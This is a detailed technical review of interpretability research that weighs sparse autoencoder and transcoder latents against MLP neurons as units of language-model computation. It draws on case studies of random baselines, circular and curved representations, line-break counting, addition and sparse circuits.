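Leask and colleagues measured the total harm in GPT-2 small with the "loss recovered" score, which can make an SAE look better than it is. Their baseline replaced the layer's activations with their average instead of zero. The dictionary with 768 latents scored 87.6%, and the one with 98,304 scored 97.0%. The larger dictionary did about three quarters less harm, but it needed 128 times as many latents.

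The size of an error doesn't show how much the model uses it, and neither does the number of latents in a region. Shi and colleagues describe a standard SAE that devoted 593 latents to the direction of greatest variance at one site. Intervening on that direction after the first position in the text had no effect on the model. An SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs devoted only two latents to that direction.

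A dictionary could also reconstruct most of an activation but miss the part that most affects the model's answers. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), summarised by Shi and colleagues, shows how this could happen, although it did not test SAE errors. They separated the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part was built from a few directions chosen for their effect on the words the model would produce, and it contained 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

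### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A good score is evidence for the learned latents only if random ones do worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with three kinds of handicapped SAE. The researchers set part of each one at random and trained the rest as usual:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when latents fire stay random, though training can still adjust their thresholds.
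- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The researchers compared them with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The probing test measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or five latents. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. The table gives the results for one design, with about 160 active latents in Gemma's layer 12.

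| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

A language model used the labels to predict whether latents would fire, and it was almost as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (88%) as for the fully trained one (90%). Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 70%.

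The researchers conclude that such tests cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. They are right about any single score, but the baselines are stronger than the word "random" suggests. A soft-frozen direction can be 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that the SAE has learned, so it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. That is enough for a strong intervention to steer the model. When the researchers raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

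No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder has the opposite pattern. Across the settings, full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases do not show that the baseline equalled full training. In the other two layers, every SAE had an editing score close to 0.5, so the test barely distinguished them. A frozen decoder also did much worse when Makelov and colleagues tested it on the known circuit for names.

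### Recovering known features

The same study directly tests whether SAEs find true features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at once. These conditions favour the SAEs, because in a real model nobody knows how many features there are or how many are active at once.

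When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained around 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, plain Top-k, recovered 99.9%. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs failed because of how they were trained.

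The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as seems to happen in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So a dictionary can reconstruct the data well and still be mostly wrong, even when the data really are sparse sums of fixed directions. But the features were independent of one another, unlike most concepts in text. Top-k's success also did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one.

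Weak metrics can also hide real differences between dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which Chanin built artificial data with 16,384 known features. One dictionary contained 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations, yet it ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on a common test of whether removing latents can eliminate a misleading cue. Probing accuracy exceeded 99% for dictionaries whose average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If a test cannot identify the correct dictionary, a tie on it between trained and random dictionaries is weak evidence about either.

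### Clusters and untrained networks

Good reconstruction may not require a sum of several latents. In an informal weekend experiment, a researcher compared SAEs on Pythia-70M with k-means clustering, which SAEs generalise. Readers found that the first version of the results was based on different calculations of explained variance for the two methods. That version had suggested that clustering could explain up to 90% of the variance, as much as SAEs with more than 100 active latents.

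After the correction, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as the older SAE designs but less than the better ones, which often exceeded 90%. A reader who repeated the comparison on GPT-2 got about 87% for 3,072 clusters and 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. The researcher concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Still, the result shows that 85% is unimpressive by itself, because a method that assigns each activation to just one group can reach it. One reader expected clustering to do worse on larger models, whose activations may belong to many groups at once.

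As another control, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues report that these SAEs still produced latents with plausible automatic labels. An untrained transformer has learned nothing about language, but different tokens still produce different activations, and the text itself has patterns. A latent can therefore have a good label without corresponding to anything the model has learned.

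Other tests do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The labels could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned in training, but this does not show that the model computes with the latents.

The clearest contrast between SAEs on trained and untrained models comes from a study of a chess-playing transformer by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues summarise. In chess, researchers can check latents against the actual position of the pieces. The best SAEs on the trained model scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on an untrained copy. On a test of how well single latents identified facts about the board, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11. Linear classifiers trained on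 the same activations scored 0.98 on both tests, so the model represented much about the board that its SAEs did not isolate.

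## Latents that divide up a continuous variable

Whether a chess piece is on a given square is a yes-or-no fact, so a dictionary can give each such fact its own latent. Other quantities vary by degrees, such as the number of characters so far in a line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* why a model might store such a quantity on a curve. If the model used a single direction, it would have to keep 41 far enough from 42 to tell them apart, and 150 such gaps would make the vector for 150 very long. Giving each value its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring values apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

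### Six latents on a circle

The simplest case is a circle in two dimensions, with the quantity stored as an angle. Suppose an SAE covers it with six latents, whose directions have length one and point to 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°. The point at 0° needs only the first latent, with an activation of 1. The point at 20° equals 0.74 times the first direction plus 0.39 times the second. At 30° both activations are 0.58, and at 60° the first latent is off. Each latent therefore responds to one stretch of the circle, most strongly in the middle, and no point needs more than two of them. (A ReLU encoder can only approximate these activations.)

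Two coordinates would describe the plane more simply, but an SAE needs four latents to represent them, pointing right, left, up and down, because latent activations can't be negative. Averaged around the circle, the total activation is 1.27 with those four latents, 1.10 with six and 1.02 with twelve. The sparsity penalty therefore favours dividing the circle into smaller pieces, regardless of how the model uses the angle.

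Now suppose the model's next step rotates every point by 20°. Geometrically, this is one rule with one number. Described with latents, it takes twelve connections, because each of the six latents has to feed two latents in the right proportions. These connections give the right result at every angle, but a reader has to notice that they all express one rotation. If the next step instead adds two angles, a table with one entry for each pair of latents has 36 entries.

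### Days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looked for such curves by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, three groups produced circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

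The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to do arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 about days and 10 about months, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the intervention, the researchers fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation from one day's position to another's, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B almost as much as patching the whole layer. A plane taken from the SAE latents worked nearly as well. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's logit minus the new answer's was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the directly fitted plane, where lower is better. When the researchers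 reused both planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

The latents had therefore picked out a plane that the model uses. But that plane can be described with either seven day latents or one angle. Moving a point from Monday to Thursday works under both descriptions, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

The intervention also changed only the input to the calculation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model adds numbers instead of rotating the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. When they patched activity from "6+8=" into a question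 about months, the model answered "February". Such patches worked about as often as the model normally answers questions about months correctly.

It is also doubtful that the ring of days is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the space between two days represented times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

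Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the two days, rather than into the gap between them. A latent for each day, with a strength that reflects certainty, would describe these results better than a continuous angle.

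*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported earlier that distances along such curves match distances between the model's outputs. Gupta and colleagues report that steering around the ring of days has smooth effects only close to the output, where few layers remain to process the change. They caution that a day has only seven possible values, so truly continuous quantities may behave differently.

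### Latents that occur together

Latents that cover parts of the same curve don't always point in similar directions. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped latents by how often they fire on the same tokens rather than by direction. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. They then removed the links between pairs with low scores and examined the clusters that remained.

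One cluster in GPT-2 small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that connects them. The eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday when viewed alone, but viewing it with the rest of the cluster shows that it marks day names with no space before them. A label based on its top examples would miss this.

A cluster of latents in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". Intermediate phrases activate both, with the "some of" latent stronger on "many of" and the "all of" latent stronger on "almost all of". The balance between the two latents represents the amount, just as it represents the angle of 20° in the circle example. These observations show when the latents fire, but not whether later layers use the balance between them.

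Clusters became smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that the effect occurs mainly in small SAEs. However, latents that divide a curve into separate stretches never fire together, so this method cannot group them unless another latent connects them. A curve could therefore disappear from the clusters because a larger dictionary divided it more finely.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, allow for this by looking both for latents that fire together and for latents that exclude each other. For colours, days and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B, this method grouped latents better than comparing their directions did. None of the five types of SAE they trained described curves compactly. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, and the latents overlapped.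 Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit, firing on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains two known problems with SAEs. Retrained dictionaries may differ because one curve can be divided in many ways. Steering with one latent may fail because it pushes the activation off the curve.

### Counting the characters in a line

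The most detailed comparison of latents with a curve comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and work out whether the next word fits, but its input doesn't give the length of any token. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting its space and full stop, so it has to go on the next line.

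The researchers began with an attribution graph, in which latents for the current character count and for the line width activate latents for the distance to the edge. The distance latents and latents for the next word together activate latents that predict a line break. Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million represent the character count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten are active.

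The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve, as this pattern suggested, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

Line widths lie on a similar curve, and the geometric account explains how the model compares the character count with the line width. An attention head rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

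Near its output, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same comparison can be written as a list of interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two accounts as dual descriptions of one mechanism, but say that the version with latents carries a "complexity tax". They still found the mechanism through the latents. Their earlier attempts with probes and patching had failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

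Two interventions support the account. Removing the six-dimensional space greatly increased prediction errors only where the next token was a line break. Within that space, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. But the latents occupy nearly the same space as the curve, so neither experiment shows whether the latents or the curve better predicts the effects of interventions. The geometric account did lead to one correct prediction of its own. After finding the first head that compares the curves, the researchers predicted that other heads would be needed to give the output its curvature.

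They also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar places, so the division is less arbitrary than in the circle example. The match was imperfect because three latents covered the range from about 20 to 45 characters and responded differently to the line width.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the study on open models and found latents with similar hill-shaped responses, though automatic labels often left out their role in counting. The geometric account can oversimplify. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), an idealised helix explained only 18% of the variation in a model's activations for counts from 20 to 300.

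### Adding two numbers

Addition is harder to interpret because the latents and the geometry suggest different methods. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59, one group of latents estimates the size of the answer. For example, a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92. A second group computes the last digit, with a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating another for sums ending in 5. Together, the two groups give 95. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which presents the graph, compares such latents to entries in a lookup table.

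The latent for 6 and 9 also fires outside arithmetic problems, on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing this latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as their labels imply.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a smoother method. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and argue that the models add by combining angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For the last digit, each unit would be a turn of 36°, and the same rule would cover all 100 pairs of digits. Adding 6 and 9 would mean adding 216° and 324° to get 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already found a circle for each digit in two models, and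 moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number as expected.

A transcoder trained on a layer that adds angles could still learn a lookup table, because having one latent for each pair of inputs would keep few latents active at once. The *Polymer* experiment would work whether the layer adds angles or uses a lookup table, since making the answer end in 8 is the same as moving the angle that represents its last digit to 288°.

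Ablating the latent for 6 and 9 also can't show whether the model looks up sums in a table or adds angles. The latent is inactive for other pairs, so ablating it won't change the model's answers for them in either case. A better test is to damage part of the model itself. It should be possible to break a few entries in a table and leave the rest intact, whereas damage to a mechanism that adds angles should affect many sums in a regular pattern.

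Feucht and colleagues found such a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds to sums in a repeating pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and neurons with the same period together indicate the sum's position on a circle. On questions about months, ablating the two neurons that track odd and even sums moved probability to neighbouring answers across the task, as expected when a periodic mechanism is damaged.

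This makes it plausible that Haiku's lookup table partly results from the dictionary dividing up a smoother process, but Haiku may add differently. Some of its latents, such as one for answers that begin with 95, don't fit a periodic description. The circles may not be the whole mechanism in Llama either, because Feucht and colleagues had to steer them at ten times their normal strength. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* cites Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that models add with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

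### Separating a wordy description from a misleading one

In the line-breaking case, the latents seem to describe the computation correctly but with more parts than necessary. They cover the curve, and their interactions can express the rotation. In the addition case, the latents may obscure the mechanism, because a table of digit pairs looks like a set of separate memorised facts when the model may be applying one rule. For days of the week, the latents may describe the computation more accurately than the curve does.

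An experiment on line breaking could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would measure the interactions between count latents and width latents on some combinations of count and width and hold out the rest. They would then move the count and the width along their curves in small, equal steps at an early layer, using only states that natural text produces. Before each step, they would record what the latents and the rotation each predict for the attention scores and for the chance of a line break. For example, if both the count and the width rise by 5, the rotation predicts almost no change.

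If both sets of predictions hold on the combinations left out, the latents give a correct but unnecessarily long description. If only the rotation's predictions hold, the latents group the model's states but describe its next step incorrectly. The response may instead stay flat around certain counts and jump between them, as it did for the days of the week. In that case, the continuous curve would be misleading, and latents centred on those counts would be better candidates for the model's units.

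## Whether neurons do as well

A small, faithful circuit of latents is evidence that latents are the units of computation only if the model's own parts don't give equally good circuits. MLP neurons are the obvious parts to compare, because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that neurons do about as well as latents in a fairer comparison than the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which found much smaller circuits for subject–verb agreement with latents than with neurons.

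### Counting neurons before the layer mixes them

An MLP layer's down-projection matrix mixes its neurons' activations into an update for the residual stream. The earlier comparison counted the coordinates of this update as neurons. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2, and its column in the down-projection is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The update is (1, −1, 1, 1), so a circuit needs four coordinates to capture what one neuron did. In Llama 3.1 8B, each column has 4,096 entries. Like the residual stream, the update has no natural axes, whereas an SAE learns its own directions in the same space.

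Arora and colleagues counted neurons both ways in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four agreement tasks. For each task, they ranked units on 300 pairs of prompts and scored circuits of the top-ranked units on 40 other pairs. Counting neurons before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores, though SAE latents still did somewhat better.

The rest of the gap came from the ranking method. Integrated gradients needs several slopes for each estimate and can be noisy in deep models. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one slope, which it takes from a simplified copy of the model. Like the local replacement models described earlier, this copy freezes attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. It also freezes the curved part of each neuron's function. A neuron's score is then

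change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts × slope of the logit difference in the simplified model

One correction is necessary because each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. If the readings are 2 and 3, the neuron produces 6. Multiplying each reading by its slope credits 2 × 3 = 6 to the first and 3 × 2 = 6 to the second, a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

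With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits of latents from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. The simplified copy can't have inflated these scores, because the researchers used it only to choose neurons and tested the circuits in the original model. The comparison also slightly favoured latents, because their circuits could include error nodes and the neuron circuits had none. Neurons came close to latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B too.

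These small circuits are not complete explanations. The test ablated only MLP neurons, leaving the attention layers intact, and it counted a neuron at two token positions as two nodes. Some of the neurons are also hard to interpret. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron fires on plural nouns in several languages, which fits an explanation of subject-verb agreement, but another responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Automatic labels often fail to describe what a neuron responds to. For example, the label for the plural-noun neuron mentions "words indicating qualities or categories".

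### The capital of Texas in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They excluded 12 neurons that are active on every prompt, and their method picked out 257 others. From these they chose 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into the same six groups as the latents in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

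Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. These results are weaker evidence than the match between the two studies suggests, because the researchers knew which six groups to look for and used less than a tenth of the neurons. Some neurons also fit their groups poorly. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". The most convincing step in the original case was replacing Texas with California, which can't be done by rescaling active neurons.

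A more impressive test, on 50 such questions, changed only one neuron, whose label mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Setting its activation somewhere between zero and twice its normal value changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. A single neuron, with no dictionary involved, therefore has a specific and repeatable role in the second step of the reasoning.

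Neurons also provide evidence about whether the addition latents in Haiku, which looked like entries in a table, were artefacts of the dictionary. For each possible last digit of a sum, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama whose contribution to the answer separated sums ending in that digit from all others, with scores of at least 0.94 (0.5 is chance). These neurons are in layers 21 to 28, after the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the periodic neurons that do the adding. A model that adds by a periodic method can therefore also have units for single digits, which it uses in a later step to turn the result into an answer.

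### Models trained with mostly zero weights

The neurons in Llama are mixed partly because each one connects to thousands of coordinates. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with far fewer connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up these scarce connections, so training favors keeping it in one place.

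They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model has to end the string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, so it shows where the string began. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so it shows which kind to use. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

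The circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. This method should fail on some unfamiliar inputs. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, a ten-token list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and is correctly treated as nested. If the same list runs to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the circuit treats it as flat. A stray bracket in a comment should cause the opposite mistake, making the circuit treat a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures, and found that long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Few circuits of latents have passed a test of this kind.

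This success came from models built to be readable. The researchers chose to interpret circuits that looked simple, and on harder tasks concepts were still spread over several nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. The team linked a sparse model to an ordinary four-layer model, and changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's output as expected. But the link is a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's activations as its latents, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary model's neurons are units.

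The search for small circuits can also find ones that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then made up a nonsense task where the next word had to be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "she" or "he".

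Another of Drori's tests used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matches the first name. The two people always had different genders in the examples used to find the circuit, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many runs produced circuits that used only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The whole model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful.

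A reader of Drori's post suspected, but had not checked, that the recent neuron circuits have the same problem. With enough nodes to delete, one can find a set whose effects happen to cancel. This is less likely in the agreement circuits, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution rather than searching for the set with the best score. The circuits' high completeness is also harder to explain this way, since ablating the chosen neurons alone destroyed the behaviour. The same suspicion applies to circuits of latents, so it doesn't favour either kind of unit.

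### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons and latents both give good circuits, they may sometimes be the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a latent a neuron feature if it reads and writes nearly the same directions as a single neuron, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 for both. The neurons in these models multiply two readings, so a neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of input and strongly negative on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

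A cosine of 0.6 is far above chance. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, or 20,480 units after the split, and a random direction's best match among that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.08. The table gives results at the 0.6 threshold for one family of transcoders, with 262,000 latents each, two thirds of the way through the model.

| Model | Latents that copy a neuron | Their share of all latent activations |
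|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The copies are a minority of the dictionary but fire much more often than other latents. The stricter threshold of 0.7 gives lower figures. Copies made up 14% to 59% of active latents when averaged over the second half of each model, with about half of the transcoders above 50%, and 10% to 46% in the first half. Early and late layers differ more in attribution graphs. In moderately pruned graphs from nine transcoders, copies made up 11% to 27% of the latents in the first third of the layers and 38% to 72% in the last third.

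Several latents from earlier case studies correspond to individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents in Gemma 3 4B that track the number of characters in a line, as Gurnee and colleagues had done in Haiku. Seven of the eight clearest ones in layer 20 followed the response of a single neuron.

They also returned to the 28 addition neurons in Llama. In one transcoder, 87 latents wrote mainly to the directions those neurons use, and 63 of the 87 closely matched a neuron's output. Ablating all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, almost as much as ablating the neurons did. Ablating only the 63 cut it to 75.2%, and ablating only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. But ablating the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points, so the 24 seem to back up some of the information the 63 carry, although the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete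 training.

These matches partly support the case for latents, because transcoder training uses only a layer's inputs and outputs yet often finds the layer's neurons. But where a latent copies a neuron, a researcher could have used the neuron and avoided the reconstruction error.

### Whether the remaining latents match anything

The argument that transcoders do more than copy the neurons depends on the latents that don't copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski give three reasons to doubt that these latents correspond to anything stable in the layer.

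As mentioned earlier, the transcoder's Jacobian matched the layer's poorly in Gemma 3 4B. The copies, which are latents that read and write a neuron's directions, matched the layer about as well on their own as the whole transcoder did, with a cosine of about 0.3. The other latents reached only about 0.05. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a copy, because such a latent reproduces its neuron's term in the layer's Jacobian. A real feature spread thinly over many neurons could match less well. The low score still means that the other latents capture little of how the layer responds to small changes, though the study did not test larger interventions.

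The results from training with different random seeds depend on the type of transcoder. In a Top-k transcoder with 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of these copied neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 reappeared, and slightly under half were copies, so making the dictionary 32 times larger only roughly doubled the number of reproducible latents. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, 67,000 reappeared but only 13,000 latents copied neurons, so at least 54,000 reproducible latents were not copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain these latents, which contradict their broader claim that only neuron copies are stable. The exception matters because most of the published transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

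A similar split appears in how far latents move during training. In a Top-k transcoder, latents that copied neurons ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The others kept a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, so much of what they read was left over from initialization. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that were still active had moved far, whether or not they copied neurons.

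The dictionary that training finds can also depend on how its latents are initialized. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a Top-k transcoder's latents to the neurons' reading directions instead of random ones. This raised the share of latents that read roughly the same direction as a neuron (a cosine above 0.5) from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well even when only one of them stays close to the layer's neurons.

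### What latents add

Latents still do better than neurons in several ways. Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output more accurately. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the result was worse than replacing the output with its average. A trained linear correction fixed much of this. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the output less accurately. This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct hardly affects the model's predictions. But the correction was trained to match those predictions and standard transcoders aren't, so the comparison favoured neurons. Attribution graphs built from one set of JumpReLU transcoders also traced more of the output back to the prompt than graphs built from the same number of neurons.

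Neurons are less consistent than latents when weakly active. In one test, an AI judge saw ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which of the two units a new text activated. The judge did about as well with neurons as with latents when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse with neurons when the texts came from the whole range. The transcoder's copies of neurons partly avoid this problem because they typically fire about a third as often as the neurons they match.

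Neurons and latents differ most on common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron and the latent that best detected the pair in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that activated the chosen unit most contained the pair for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. Groups of eight neurons could still detect the pairs very accurately, so the information was available from several neurons together but not from any single one.

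That figure also depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for one transcoder and 2.6% for another with a simpler design. In a newer Gemma model that splits each layer into many small MLPs and uses only a few on each token, neurons reached 20.1%. But neurons did better than latents on 113 broader classification tasks in Gemma 3 4B, where the best neuron beat the best latent on 70 and lost on 18.

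Latents can also help in late layers, when several neurons with mixed meanings together express one concept. When Gemma 3 4B is given the Russian word for "red" to translate, three relevant neurons activate in layer 22 of 34. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A Top-k transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' outputs reproduced one of these latents with a cosine of 0.85, versus 0.73 for the best single neuron. If later layers respond to this sum and not to its separate parts, the latent is a better unit than any of the neurons. The study did not test this. Another transcoder for the same layer had only copies of the three neurons, with their mixed meanings.

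The case for latents is therefore weakest in late layers and for things like grammatical number, last digits and naming capitals. In these cases, circuits of neurons are about as small as circuits of latents, and many of the latents are copies of neurons. A description in neurons is also exact, but it can be too long to follow. The circuit for the Dallas prompt needed 257 neurons, and the researchers understood it by picking a few and grouping them, much as others had to group latents. These results mean that a small circuit of latents is no longer evidence that latents are the model's units, though they don't prove that single neurons are the units.

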